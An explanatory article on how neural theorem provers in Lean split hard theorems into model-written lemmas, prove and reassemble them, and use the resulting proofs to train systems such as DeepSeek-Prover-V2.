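# How neural theorem provers split theorems into self-generated lemmas and train on the proofs

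## Lean proofs, missing steps and the shortage of training signal

Neural theorem provers are language models that write mathematical proofs in a formal language that a computer can check step by step. Much of the current work uses Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft Research in 2013. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) calls Lean the focal point of AI-driven proof methods. When a theorem is too hard to prove directly, some provers have a model propose intermediate statements, called lemmas, prove each one separately, and combine the results into a proof of the theorem. The finished proofs then become training data. Mathematicians also break long proofs into lemmas, but here a model invents them, and they may be false or no easier to prove than the theorem.

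### What Lean checks

A small example is the inequality a² + b² + c² ≥ ab + bc + ca, which holds for all real numbers a, b and c. In Lean 4, the current version, it looks like this:

```lean
theorem sum_sq (a b c : ℝ) :
    a^2 + b^2 + c^2 ≥ a*b + b*c + c*a := by
  sorry
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement. It gives the theorem's name, three real variables and, after the colon, the claim. Any further hypotheses would appear in brackets next to the variables, but this theorem has none. The word `by` opens the proof, which is missing here.

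During a proof Lean maintains a proof state, a list of the goals still open, each with the assumptions available for it. At the start there is one goal:

```
a b c : ℝ
⊢ a^2 + b^2 + c^2 ≥ a*b + b*c + c*a
```

Everything listed above the symbol ⊢ can be used in the proof, and the formula after it remains to be shown. A human or model changes this state with tactics, which are commands that close a goal, replace it with new goals, or fail. Some tactics carry out many proof steps at once. For example, `ring` proves algebraic identities, and `linarith` looks for a combination of known linear inequalities that yields the goal.

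*PutnamBench* (Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues, 2024) includes a complete short proof that the language model GPT-4 found. The theorem is that for any integers a, b ≥ 2 there are positive integers x, y, z with ab = xy + xz + yz + 1. The proof introduces the variables, sets x = a − 1, y = b − 1, z = 1, and leaves the rest to `linarith` and `ring`. The line that sets x, y and z contains the whole idea. Harder proofs need many such lines, and the automation can't supply them.

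According to the Lean Language Reference's *Tactic Proofs*, every tactic constructs a proof term, an explicit piece of evidence for the theorem, which a small program called the kernel then checks independently. A bug in a tactic can therefore produce a confusing error message but cannot make Lean accept an invalid proof. The kernel does not check whether the formal statement means what its author intended, which the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* treats as a separate question from whether the proof is valid. This distinction matters more than usual when a model writes new statements as well as proofs.

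The placeholder `sorry` closes any goal. The *Tactics* chapter of Theorem Proving in Lean 4, the official textbook, uses it to close the unprovable goal 2 + x = 5, where x is an arbitrary number. Lean compiles the file but prints a warning. The placeholder uses an axiom named `sorryAx`, which can prove anything according to the documentation of Lean's standard axioms, so marking a claim `sorry` adds no support for it. In the manual for Mathlib, the community's library of formalized mathematics, *Control flow* recommends using `sorry` in place of unfinished parts of a proof to keep its overall structure syntactically correct.

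### Two ways to state a missing step

The tactic `have` introduces an intermediate claim in the middle of a proof. A teaching page, Imperial College London's *have*, likens it to writing "I now claim that" in an ordinary argument. The claim becomes a goal of its own, and afterwards it joins the assumptions. With three such claims the inequality becomes:

```lean
theorem sum_sq (a b c : ℝ) :
    a^2 + b^2 + c^2 ≥ a*b + b*c + c*a := by
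  have h1 : (a - b)^2 ≥ 0 := sorry
  have h2 : (b - c)^2 ≥ 0 := sorry
  have h3 : (c - a)^2 ≥ 0 := sorry
  nlinarith [h1, h2, h3]
```

This is a proof sketch, a Lean proof whose subgoals have statements but no proofs yet. When Lean reaches the last line, the proof state is:

```
a b c : ℝ
h1 : (a - b)^2 ≥ 0
h2 : (b - c)^2 ≥ 0
h3 : (c - a)^2 ≥ 0
⊢ a^2 + b^2 + c^2 ≥ a*b + b*c + c*a
```

The three squares add up to 2(a² + b² + c²) − 2(ab + bc + ca). This sum cannot be negative, and halving the inequality gives the theorem. `nlinarith`, which is like `linarith` but also handles some products, finds this combination. Replacing the first `sorry` with `sq_nonneg (a - b)`, a library fact that the square is nonnegative, and the other two with the corresponding facts completes the proof.

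A subgoal can also stand outside the theorem, as a lemma stated before it. The difference is easiest to see with a hypothesis in play. Suppose the theorem also assumed a + b + c = 1, and the argument needed c = 1 − a − b. Inside the proof, a `have` could state that equation and nothing else, because the assumption is already in the proof state. A lemma has no access to that state and must carry the assumption itself:

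```lean
lemma last_part (a b c : ℝ) (h : a + b + c = 1) :
    c = 1 - a - b := by
  linarith
```

Without `h` the lemma is false. A lemma takes extra bookkeeping, but a prover can reuse it unchanged in a second attempt at the theorem or in the proof of a different one.

### Provers and how researchers score them

Models write Lean proofs in two main ways. In the step-by-step design, the model reads the current proof state and proposes the next tactic, Lean runs it, and a search procedure decides which resulting states to pursue. Yao describes this as the first approach to automating Lean proofs. A whole-proof prover instead writes the entire proof as one text, and Lean checks it at the end. Several newer provers have dropped the explicit search and let the model explore through long reasoning before it writes the proof.

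Most comparisons use two benchmarks. One, miniF2F, contains 488 formal statements at the level of high-school competitions, split into validation and test sets of 244 each. Of these, 260 come from MATH, a dataset of school mathematics problems, 160 come from the AMC, AIME and IMO contests, and 68 were written by the benchmark's makers. The original paper, *MiniF2F* (2021), lists thin coverage of geometry and combinatorics as a limitation. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) later found that 16 statements could not be proved and that the formal and informal versions of more than half the problems did not match.

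PutnamBench takes its problems from the Putnam competition for North American undergraduates. It had 640 Lean statements at release, and UT Austin's *PutnamBench* page now lists 672, so totals differ between papers. GPT-4 proved one of the 640 in 2024. On its *Aleph prover* page, Logical Intelligence reports that its own product had proved all 672 as of August 2026.

The usual score is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds, and it depends heavily on k. A table in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) lists Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill, a whole-proof model with 7 billion parameters, at 52.5% on the miniF2F test half with one attempt per problem, 63.1% with 32 and 70.8% with 1,024. BFS-Prover, a step-by-step system in the same table, also reaches about 70.8%, with a budget given as 2048 × 2 × 600. The two budgets aren't directly comparable,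 because one attempt by a search-based prover may call the model many times. The systems may therefore have used different amounts of compute to reach similar scores.

If each attempt at a theorem succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is 0 when p = 0, however large k is. When p = 1/1000, the prover finds a proof within 32 attempts about 3% of the time and within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time.

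### Why unproved theorems teach nothing

Provers train largely on their own successful proofs. In expert iteration, the current model attempts the problems that earlier rounds left unsolved, Lean checks the attempts, and a new model trains on the existing training set plus the accepted proofs. A theorem that no attempt proves adds nothing to that set, so the next model may have improved by training on other problems but has had no proof of that theorem to train on.

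Reinforcement learning runs into the same wall. The standard reward is 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 if it does not. Ren and colleagues use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of attempts at the same theorem and compares them with one another. In the form that Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, set out, attempt i with reward rᵢ receives the advantage

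Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the group. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. With 32 attempts and a single success, the mean is 1/32, the successful proof gets an advantage of about 5.6, and each failure gets about −0.18. So one lucky proof in 32 pushes the model hard. With no success, every reward equals the mean and every numerator is zero. (The denominator is zero too, so implementations usually add a small constant to it or skip the group.) Either way the 32 failures leave no trace of what to do differently.

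A group of 32 successes also provides no training signal, though that loss hardly matters. Ren and colleagues therefore restricted their reinforcement learning to problems that were challenging but that the model could already sometimes solve. This keeps the computation useful, but it excludes the theorems the model cannot yet solve, which are the ones we would most like it to learn from.

One response is to grade proofs in more detail. Lean reports where a proof first fails, and Kim and Yun used that report to treat the tactics before the first error differently from those after it. On miniF2F, this raised one 7-billion-parameter model from 55.9% to 57.1% with 32 attempts per problem, and from 56.7% to 59.2% with 64. These gains are modest, and finer grading may have limited benefit because a tactic can be valid without helping to finish the proof. Decomposition instead changes the problems.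 It looks for statements close to the unproved theorem that the prover can prove, and uses those proofs as training signal.

### What a decomposition proves, and what its failure leaves open

Let T be the theorem and Γ its hypotheses. A decomposition of T consists of subgoals L₁, …, Lₙ together with an assembly, a proof of T that may use the subgoals as well as Γ. If the subgoals are `have` statements, each may also rely on the ones above it, and the proofs required are

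- Γ ⊢ L₁
- Γ, L₁ ⊢ L₂, and so on up to Γ, L₁, …, Lₙ₋₁ ⊢ Lₙ
- Γ, L₁, …, Lₙ ⊢ T

The last of these is the assembly. For the inequality, n is 3, Γ is empty, and the assembly is the `nlinarith` line. Lean can check that line while all three subgoals are still `sorry`, so a system can find out whether the pieces would suffice before trying to prove them. The definition doesn't require the pieces to be easier than T, since n = 1 and L₁ = T satisfies it.

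When all n + 1 proofs exist, T is proved. L₁ follows from Γ; L₂ follows from Γ and L₁, hence from Γ alone; and so on to T. The proof is valid however strange the subgoals look and however a model came up with them.

Failed proof attempts are much harder to interpret than successful ones. Suppose the prover has made 32 attempts at L₂ and Lean has rejected them all. L₂ may be false, perhaps because of a mistyped exponent, or it may be true but hard for this prover. The rejections are weak evidence for either explanation, because a prover that succeeds on a true subgoal once in 1,000 attempts will fail 32 times in a row about 97% of the time. A proof that L₂ is false would settle the question, but failed attempts to prove L₂ don't produce one. Even if L₂ is false, T may still be provable by another route. A failure in the assembly is also ambiguous, because `nlinarith` can miss a derivation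 that exists.

Splitting a theorem into lemmas can still reduce the number of attempts needed and produce training data even when the full proof fails. In an idealized example, a proof of T needs three independent parts, and the model gets each right one time in ten. An attempt at the whole proof then succeeds once in 1,000 tries. If the model works on the parts separately and keeps each one it proves, it needs about ten attempts per part, or 30 in all. If it never proves the third part, it can still train on the first two as verified theorems, whereas failed attempts at the whole proof would have left none. This calculation assumes that the model has already found the right three parts and that they are easy to combine. Real decompositions often fail to meet one or the other of these assumptions.

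### Draft, Sketch, and Prove

Freek Wiedijk described formal sketches with gaps as early as 2003. In *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (2022), Jiang, Welleck and colleagues had language models write the sketches. They used Isabelle, another proof assistant, partly because its automated prover, Sledgehammer, was stronger than those available elsewhere. First, a human or a language model drafted an informal proof. Codex, an OpenAI model, then translated it into a formal sketch, guided by three worked examples in its prompt. Finally, Sledgehammer and eleven standard tactics tried to close every gap. An attempt counted as a failure if any gap stayed open, whatever the reason.

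On the test half of miniF2F, the automated prover alone solved 20.9% of the problems. Sketches from human-written proofs raised this to 39.3%, and sketches from drafts by Minerva, a Google model trained on mathematical text, raised it to 38.9%. These are historical figures, and the comparison somewhat favors the sketching method, which had 100 sketches per problem. In a more controlled test, Codex wrote complete formal proofs instead of sketches and solved 30.3%, so leaving gaps for the automated prover to fill added about nine points.

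Jiang and colleagues also read 50 of Minerva's informal proofs that had led to verified formal proofs. Only 29 were entirely correct, so a verified proof does not show that the informal argument behind it was sound. For 13 of the other 21, the automated prover found its own proof and made almost no use of the informal one. For the remaining eight, the sketch skipped or repaired the faulty step.

Later systems kept the overall method but replaced most of its components. In DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Ren and colleagues moved to Lean, had one general-purpose model reason informally and write the sketch in the same response, and used a trained neural prover instead of Sledgehammer to fill the gaps. They also used the proved subgoals and the assembled proofs as training data. Jiang and colleagues had never trained their models on the proofs they found, so solving one problem did not help the models solve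 the next.

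## How a theorem is split, its parts proved and the proof put together

Most systems that prove a theorem through subgoals follow the same recursive procedure. In outline, with D as a limit on depth and K as a limit on the number of sketches, it looks like this:

```
prove(T, depth):
    attempt a direct proof of T; if Lean accepts one, return it
    if depth = D, return failure
    repeat up to K times:
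        write a sketch S of T, with sorry in every gap
        compile S and correct its errors; if errors remain, start a new sketch
        for each gap i in S:
            write the gap as a standalone statement L[i]
            P[i] = prove(L[i], depth + 1)
            if P[i] is a failure, drop S and start a new sketch
        put each P[i] into its gap in S
        compile the result; if Lean accepts it without sorry, return it
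    return failure
```

The function calls itself, so a subgoal gets the same treatment as the original theorem, including a sketch of its own if direct attempts to prove it fail. Language models write the sketches and proofs, and Lean compiles them.

Varambally, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Hilbert*, describe a system of that name and print its proof of a miniF2F problem from the 2002 AMC contest. The theorem is that if n is a positive integer and 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/n is an integer, then n = 42. The largest DeepSeek-Prover-V2 model had failed to prove it in more than 8,000 attempts, while Hilbert needed a single round of splitting. A simplified sketch based on its subgoals is:

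```lean
theorem amc (n : ℕ) (h₀ : 0 < n)
    (h₁ : (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/n : ℚ).den = 1) : n = 42 := by
  have h_sum : (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/n : ℚ)
      = (41*n + 42 : ℚ) / (42*n) := by sorry
  have h_div : 42*n ∣ 41*n + 42 := by sorry
  have h_quot : ∀ k : ℕ, 41*n + 42 = 42*n*k → k = 1 := by sorry
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := h_div
  rw [h_quot k hk] at hk
  omega
```

The hypothesis `h₁` expresses "is an integer" by requiring the sum, in lowest terms, to have denominator 1. The subgoal `h_sum` adds the fractions, `h_div` states that the denominator divides the numerator, and `h_quot` states that the quotient must be 1. The last three lines assemble the proof. They name the quotient k, replace it with 1, and pass the equation 41n + 42 = 42n to `omega`, a tactic for linear arithmetic on integers.

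### Where the sketch comes from

A general-purpose model can plan the proof and write the sketch in the same response. Ren and colleagues do this with DeepSeek-V3 and tell it to omit the proofs, because general-purpose models struggle to write complete ones in Lean. Davis (2025), in *Gödel's Poetry*, uses GPT-5 and gives it library theorems found by a search. He prompts it to write lemmas that are simpler than the theorem but not trivial, and that together imply it.

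Hilbert writes an informal proof before translating it into Lean. A general-purpose model, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, writes up to five search queries, and a search engine returns five Mathlib theorems for each. The model keeps the relevant ones and writes a detailed informal proof. In a separate prompt, it is then given this proof and told to write a Lean sketch with a `have` statement for each step. Each subgoal should be provable with one to three basic tactics, and the part that assembles the subgoals into the full proof must not use `sorry`. Having a complete argument to translate makes the sketch less likely to skip a step. But Hilbert doesn't check the informal proof, so a mistake there can carry over into the Lean statements.

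In *MechMath* (Qiu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), one model call writes an informal solution and three independent calls evaluate it. The solution passes only if all three judge it correct, and the system allows up to 16 rounds of revision. A model then writes a complete Lean proof and gets up to four rounds to fix the errors that Lean reports. The system makes a sketch only if errors remain, and builds it from the failed proof.

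### Replacing the broken parts of a failed proof

Suppose a model has written this proof of the inequality from the previous section:

```lean
theorem sum_sq (a b c : ℝ) :
    a^2 + b^2 + c^2 ≥ a*b + b*c + c*a := by
  have h1 : (a - b)^2 ≥ 0 := sq_nonneg (a - b)
  have h2 : (b - c)^2 ≥ 0 := by linarith
  have h3 : (c - a)^2 ≥ 0 := sq_nonneg (c - a)
  nlinarith [h1, h2, h3]
```

Lean rejects it because `linarith` cannot establish on its own that squares are nonnegative. MechMath's repair tool, the Sorrifier, finds the smallest block around the error, which here is the `have` block for `h2`. It keeps the statement of `h2` and replaces `by linarith` with `sorry`. The file now compiles with one gap, whereas a sketch written from scratch would have had three.

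When a proof has several errors, the tool makes one replacement at a time and recompiles after each, because a single error in Lean often causes others further down that disappear once the faulty step is replaced. Removing everything Lean flagged at the start would also delete good code. If the error is in a `calc` block, which chains equalities or inequalities, the tool replaces the whole chain. Otherwise, it cuts the proof off at the error and adds `sorry`.

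Qiu and colleagues report that this kept an average of 74.5% of the original lines in 104 successful uses on miniF2F. On ProverBench, a set of 325 formal problems released with DeepSeek-Prover-V2, it kept 71.1% in 135 uses. Individual cases ranged from 5% to 98%. The share of lines kept doesn't measure how much of the difficulty is gone, since the one broken line may be the hard one. That line may also be false, as in one attempt at a Putnam problem, where the tool replaced an inequality that fails at y = 0.5.

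A small comparison gives some evidence that keeping the sound parts helps. Qiu and colleagues took four problems from the 2025 Putnam competition and allowed 128 model calls on each. Rewriting the formal proof from scratch each time solved none of them, repairing one proof repeatedly solved three, and MechMath solved all four. On the problem where repair took longest, MechMath needed 88 calls and 114 minutes, compared with 126 calls and 518 minutes for repair. The informal plan still mattered. In a separate test without it, MechMath failed on one of the four problems and needed 44 statements instead of 10 on another.

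This kind of repair cannot fix every failure. One ProverBench problem required showing that a number with remainder 3 on division by 4 has a prime factor with the same remainder. The model tried induction, but its induction hypothesis did not have the form that the next step needed, and no `sorry` further down could fix that. The system discarded the proof and wrote a new one, in which the claim covered every m up to n. The new proof failed only at a small step inside the induction, showing that a certain number b is positive, which the Sorrifier could repair.

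### Turning a gap into a standalone statement

That small step also shows why extraction needs care. At that point in the proof, a is the smallest prime factor of n + 1, and the proof state contains the equation n + 1 = a·b. Since n + 1 is not zero, b can't be zero either. Without the equation, the claim says that every natural number is positive, which is false for 0. A correct extraction is:

```lean
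lemma b_pos (n a b : ℕ) (hab : n + 1 = a * b) : 0 < b := by
  sorry
```

The lemma omits the assumption that a is prime because the argument never uses it. A standalone lemma must declare its variables and state its assumptions, some of which may not appear in the theorem's statement. For example, an earlier tactic in the proof produced `hab`.

The context is simpler when the sketch is a plain list of `have` statements. Everything available to a subgoal is then either a hypothesis of the theorem or an earlier subgoal. Ren and colleagues extract from sketches of this kind in two steps. They take the theorem's statement and replace its conclusion with the subgoal, which for `h_div` gives:

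```lean
lemma h_div_alone (n : ℕ) (h₀ : 0 < n)
    (h₁ : (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/n : ℚ).den = 1) :
    42*n ∣ 41*n + 42 := by sorry
```

Then they add the earlier subgoals as premises:

```lean
lemma h_div_given_sum (n : ℕ) (h₀ : 0 < n)
    (h₁ : (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/n : ℚ).den = 1)
    (h_sum : (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/n : ℚ)
      = (41*n + 42 : ℚ) / (42*n)) :
    42*n ∣ 41*n + 42 := by sorry
```

In the notation of the previous section, `h_div_alone` is Γ ⊢ L₂ and `h_div_given_sum` is Γ, L₁ ⊢ L₂. Ren and colleagues use the version with premises to solve hard problems, and they use both versions as training problems.

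The version with premises is usually easier, because the prover can use `h_sum` without finding and proving it again. It can also start work on `h_div` before `h_sum` has a proof, since `h_sum` is an assumption. The drawback is that if `h_sum` were false, a proof of `h_div_given_sum` would not establish `h_div` from the theorem's own hypotheses. A proof of `h_div_alone` does not depend on `h_sum`, so the prover could reuse it with a different sketch.

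Some subgoals are much easier to prove with earlier subgoals as premises. Davis gives a sketch of the theorem that there are infinitely many primes, stated as "for every n there is a prime p > n". The earlier subgoals state that one can form the product P of all primes up to n, that P + 1 has a prime divisor, and that any such divisor exceeds n. The last subgoal repeats the theorem word for word, so proving it without premises is the same problem as proving the original theorem. With the earlier subgoals as premises, the proof takes a few lines that chain them together.

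### What happens when context goes missing

Extra hypotheses do no logical harm, but they make the statement longer and may slow down tactics that search through all of them, so it helps to remove irrelevant ones. Removing too many is much worse, because the statement may become false. In Hilbert's extracted version of `h_sum`, the model dropped `h₁`, which adding fractions does not require, and kept 0 < n. If it had also dropped 0 < n, the lemma would have failed at n = 0. Lean defines division by zero to give 0, so the left side would be 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7 + 0 = 41/42 and the right side 42/0 = 0.

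Local definitions can also go missing. Problem 3 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) concerns a class of functions called "bonza". MechMath's proof defines a particular function F and includes the claim that F is bonza. The extracted lemma treats F as a variable, so F's definition has to be included as an explicit equation. Without it, the lemma would state that every function F is bonza, which is false for the constant function 2, for example. In the finished proof, the call to the lemma therefore supplies F, the meaning of "bonza", an auxiliary function from which the proof builds F, the fact that the auxiliary function's values are positive, and short proofs that both functions equal their definitions.

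Systems collect this context in different ways. MechMath reads the proof state that Lean reports at each `sorry` and uses a model to identify which hypotheses the goal needs. Davis extended a Lean server to return a sketch's syntax tree, which is the compiler's breakdown of the code into parts. His program searches the tree for `have` statements that end in `sorry`. In Hilbert, a language model rewrites the gaps as theorems. The program counts the `have` statements to make sure none is missing, then compiles each theorem and sends any errors back to the model. Varambally and colleagues found this more reliable than parsing the source code or extracting the subgoals from Lean's internal record of proof states.

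Compiling catches a misspelled name or a wrong type, but not a missing hypothesis. A lemma with too few hypotheses makes a stronger claim than the proof needs, so the rest of the proof can still use it. The version of `h_sum` without 0 < n compiles, and so does the assembly that relies on it. The mistake only shows up when the prover keeps failing to prove the lemma, and those failures alone don't distinguish it from a lemma that is true but hard.

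Both Hilbert and MechMath therefore use a language model to check whether an extracted statement is true as written. In MechMath, these checks flagged extraction errors in 4.85% of the subgoals for the 2025 IMO, 3.05% for the 2025 Putnam and 1.92% for ProverBench. The paper's table gives 0% for miniF2F, though its text mentions one case. These rates count only the errors the model flagged, so the true rates may be higher.

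*MerLean-Prover* (Li, Zhu and Ren, 2026) describes a similar case in a proof of a theorem by Burnside about groups. One helper lemma was false as stated because it lacked a hypothesis. A checking model found the omission, and a planning model rewrote the statement.

### Putting the proofs back

Gödel's Poetry joins the pieces by pasting. It takes the text of each subgoal's proof and puts it into the sketch in place of the corresponding `sorry`. Hilbert and MechMath leave the lemmas as separate theorems above the main one and replace each `sorry` with a call. In the AMC example, such a call would read:

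```lean
have h_div : 42*n ∣ 41*n + 42 := h_div_given_sum n h₀ h₁ h_sum
```

The call has to supply every hypothesis of the lemma. If the lemma requires something the sketch doesn't have at that point, Lean reports an error. Hilbert checks this early by compiling the main theorem with all its calls while the lemmas are still `sorry`, and the prover starts on the lemmas only if that compilation succeeds. Proving a lemma later cannot break the main theorem, because a call depends only on the lemma's statement.

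A proof that compiles on its own may fail when pasted into the full proof, because the proof state there is different. More hypotheses may be available, and a name may refer to something else. Tactics such as `linarith` process every hypothesis in the state, so the extra ones can make the proof run out of time. The final compilation checks whether the pasted proof still works.

### Why separate proofs take fewer attempts

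The previous section gave an example in which three lemmas, each with a proof rate of 0.1, took about 30 attempts separately and 1,000 together. The general rule is simple. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it takes 1/p attempts on average to get a success. An attempt at the whole proof succeeds only if all n parts are right at once, which has probability p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ if the parts are independent, so the average is

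1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ).

When the prover works on the lemmas one at a time, it can keep each proof that Lean accepts, and the average is

1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/pₙ.

The saving depends on how evenly the difficulty is spread. In each row of this table, an attempt at the whole proof succeeds once in 1,000 tries:

| Proof rates of the three lemmas | Attempts, whole proof | Attempts, separate lemmas |
|---|---|---|
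| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1,000 | 30 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.004 | 1,000 | 254 |
| 1, 1, 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,002 |

The last row is a split that achieves nothing, because one lemma contains all the difficulty of the theorem.

Splitting also helps when the total number of attempts is fixed. With 32 attempts at each lemma in the first row, 96 in total, the prover finds all three proofs about 90% of the time. If it makes all 96 attempts at the whole theorem instead, it succeeds about 9% of the time. Attempts at a lemma are usually shorter than attempts at the whole theorem, so counting attempts probably understates how much computation splitting saves.

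These figures assume that success on each lemma is independent, but a model that proves one lemma may be more likely to prove the others in the same attempt. In the extreme case, one attempt in ten proves all three lemmas and the rest prove none. Proving the whole theorem at once then takes 10 attempts on average, while proving the lemmas separately takes 30.

The figures also assume that the prover already has a correct sketch. If only one sketch in ten is correct, and the prover makes up to 32 attempts at each of a sketch's three lemmas, it will need about 11 sketches on average, or up to roughly 1,000 attempts. But an attempt at the whole proof would also have to find the right plan. If it does so one time in ten, the average rises from 1,000 attempts to 10,000. Splitting still reduces the number of attempts, but by a factor of about 10 instead of 33.

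### Splitting again, and when to stop

In the second row of the table, one lemma accounts for 250 of the 254 attempts. The procedure is recursive so that a hard lemma like this one can itself be split. If it breaks into three parts, each with a proof rate of 0.1, proving them takes 30 attempts on average instead of 250.

Hilbert tries to prove a subgoal directly before splitting it further. The specialized prover makes four attempts at each subgoal. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the prover succeeds within four attempts only about 34% of the time, so many subgoals that it could prove with more attempts will remain. The general-purpose model judges whether each remaining subgoal is true and provable. If it finds a fault, it revises the sketch from the faulty subgoal onward. If it finds none, it tries to write a short proof itself, starting afresh up to six times and using Lean's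 error messages to correct each proof repeatedly. The system abandons a start if the proof is still wrong and has grown beyond 30 lines, which Varambally and colleagues take as a sign that the subgoal needs splitting. Hilbert writes a sketch of the subgoal only after these attempts fail.

It allows five levels of splitting. If a subgoal at the deepest level fails, the sketch that contains it fails too, and the system writes another, up to four for each statement. The number of statements can grow quickly. If every sketch had five subgoals and none of them was proved directly, the deepest level would have 5⁵ = 3,125 statements, not counting those from repeated sketches.

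Gödel's Poetry splits a theorem through at most 20 levels by default. Its prover makes up to 32 attempts to prove a statement, each with two rounds of self-correction, before the system tries a sketch. If Lean rejects the sketch, a model can correct it up to six times. The search then proceeds breadth-first, processing all the subgoals at one depth before moving to the next. Even with two subgoals per sketch, 20 levels would allow more than a million statements at the bottom, so money or time would normally run out first. The limit is more useful for stopping a long chain in which each statement leads to one slightly different statement.

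When a subgoal exceeds the depth limit, Davis has the system go back to a statement at least two levels above it and split that statement differently, because a new sketch for the statement directly above would produce subgoals that are also too deep. If no higher statement has retries left, the attempt ends.

MechMath needs a different kind of rule because its repair tool can turn any failed proof into a file that compiles. If the first line of a proof is wrong, the tool may replace the whole proof with a single `sorry`, and the extracted subgoal is then the statement the system started with. Without a check, the system could repeat this forever. Qiu and colleagues treat an identical subgoal as a sign of no progress and send the statement back for another attempt at a formal proof. After a set number of retries, the system counts the statement as unprovable and stops.

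MerLean-Prover has a time limit, normally four hours. It keeps the proof as a list of statements ordered by dependence and revises the list as it goes. If it gets stuck on a statement, one model call checks whether the statement is true and another decides whether to split it or try again. In the Burnside example, the list grew from 6 statements to 32 before the proof was complete. Li and colleagues also report a trial run on a different theorem in which the list reached 58 statements and the proof took 17 hours. They suspect this happened because the proof followed a route for which Mathlib has few ready-made lemmas, but they haven't confirmed it.

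All four systems split theorems at test time, using existing models without training them further. Varambally and colleagues list training on Hilbert's proofs as future work, though Ren and colleagues had already trained on their own system's proofs.

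## DeepSeek-Prover-V2: training on proofs assembled from subgoals

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2 in April 2025 in two sizes, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each model can work in two modes, depending on the prompt. In direct mode, it writes Lean code straight away. In reasoning mode, it first works through the problem in ordinary language and lists the lemmas it plans to use, then writes the proof. Ren and colleagues trained direct mode first, using subgoals as extra practice problems, and then trained reasoning mode using proofs assembled from subgoals as worked examples.

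### Subgoals as practice problems

Ren and colleagues trained direct mode by expert iteration, much as with two earlier DeepSeek provers, changing only the set of problems. They added statements from public datasets and from autoformalization, in which a model translates informal problems into Lean. They also added subgoals, hoping to solve harder problems from the validation half of miniF2F.

DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model with 671 billion parameters, wrote the sketches, and a 7-billion-parameter prover tried to fill the gaps. A sketch takes one long response, but filling its gaps can take many attempts, so it makes sense to use the smaller model for that step. Direct mode reduces computation further. On miniF2F, the released 7-billion model writes an average of 443 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) in direct mode, compared with 4,489 in reasoning mode.

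Each subgoal became a training problem both with and without the earlier subgoals as premises. The first subgoal has no earlier ones, so its two forms are identical, and a sketch with n subgoals yields 2n − 1 new statements. The sketch of the AMC problem in the previous section would yield five. The prover could train on its proofs of any of the five, even if the theorem remained unproved, and retry the rest in the next round.

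Ren and colleagues call this a curriculum, because the subgoals lead from statements the prover can prove toward theorems it can't. They compare it to a method by Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma, in which a model generates provable conjectures close to the theorems in its training set, and to Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which trains on variations of the problem it is trying to solve. Subgoals from a sketch have a more specific purpose than variations, since together they are supposed to imply the theorem. But the curriculum is limited by how well DeepSeek-V3 can plan a proof. If its sketch misses the main idea, the prover may train on subgoals that don't help prove the theorem.

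### Hundreds of worked examples

To train the reasoning mode, Ren and colleagues needed examples in which an informal argument leads to a Lean proof. They selected problems that the 7-billion-parameter prover had failed to solve in one piece but whose subgoals it had all proved. They put the subgoal proofs into the sketch and appended the resulting complete proof to DeepSeek-V3's original reasoning. This gave them "hundreds" of examples for the cold start, the supervised training before reinforcement learning.

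The selection removes theorems that were easy enough to prove without a sketch. It also removes sketches with a false subgoal or a broken assembly, because Lean could not have accepted the finished proof. Lean does not check DeepSeek-V3's prose, so an example can pair a flawed informal argument with a valid formal proof.

A sketch becomes a training example only if the prover proves every subgoal. If it proved each subgoal with probability 0.9, independently of the others, 59% of sketches with five subgoals would become examples, and 35% of those with ten. The examples therefore probably overrepresent theorems that split into a few manageable steps.

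In DeepSeek's training examples, the reasoning came first and produced the lemmas that the proof uses. Kimina-Prover's developers, working at about the same time, instead started with complete formal proofs and their informal counterparts, then had a general-purpose model write the reasoning that might have connected them.

Ren and colleagues then trained DeepSeek-V3-Base on these examples and the direct-mode proofs from expert iteration. The resulting prover both plans and proves, which had previously taken two models. A few hundred examples are very few for a model of this size, so they probably taught it to write a plan before the code more than they taught it new mathematics.

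### Reinforcement learning and the consistency reward

In each step of reinforcement learning, the model wrote 32 candidate proofs for each of 256 problems, or 8,192 in all, with up to 32,768 tokens per answer. The training method, GRPO, compares each proof's reward with the average for the 32 proofs of the same problem. This average replaces the second model that PPO, an older method, trains to estimate the expected reward.

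As the first section explained, a group with no accepted proof gives the model no learning signal. All 32 attempts in a group fail about 72% of the time for a theorem with a proof rate of 1%, but only about 3% of the time for one with a proof rate of 10%. Supervised training on assembled proofs can therefore help reinforcement learning indirectly, by raising the proof rate of some hard theorems so that their groups are more likely to contain an accepted proof.

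During this stage, Ren and colleagues noticed that the final proofs often departed from the lemmas in the model's own plan. Early in training, they added a consistency reward that penalized a proof for leaving out any of the planned `have` statements. They don't give a formula, but an invented penalty shows how it could work. Suppose a group has four proofs, two accepted and two rejected, and one of the accepted proofs ignores the plan. With the ordinary reward, both accepted proofs have an advantage of 1. If ignoring the plan reduces the reward from 1 to 0.5, the advantages become about 1.5 for the accepted proof that follows the plan and 0.3 for the one that does not. Training still reinforces both, but the first about five times as strongly.

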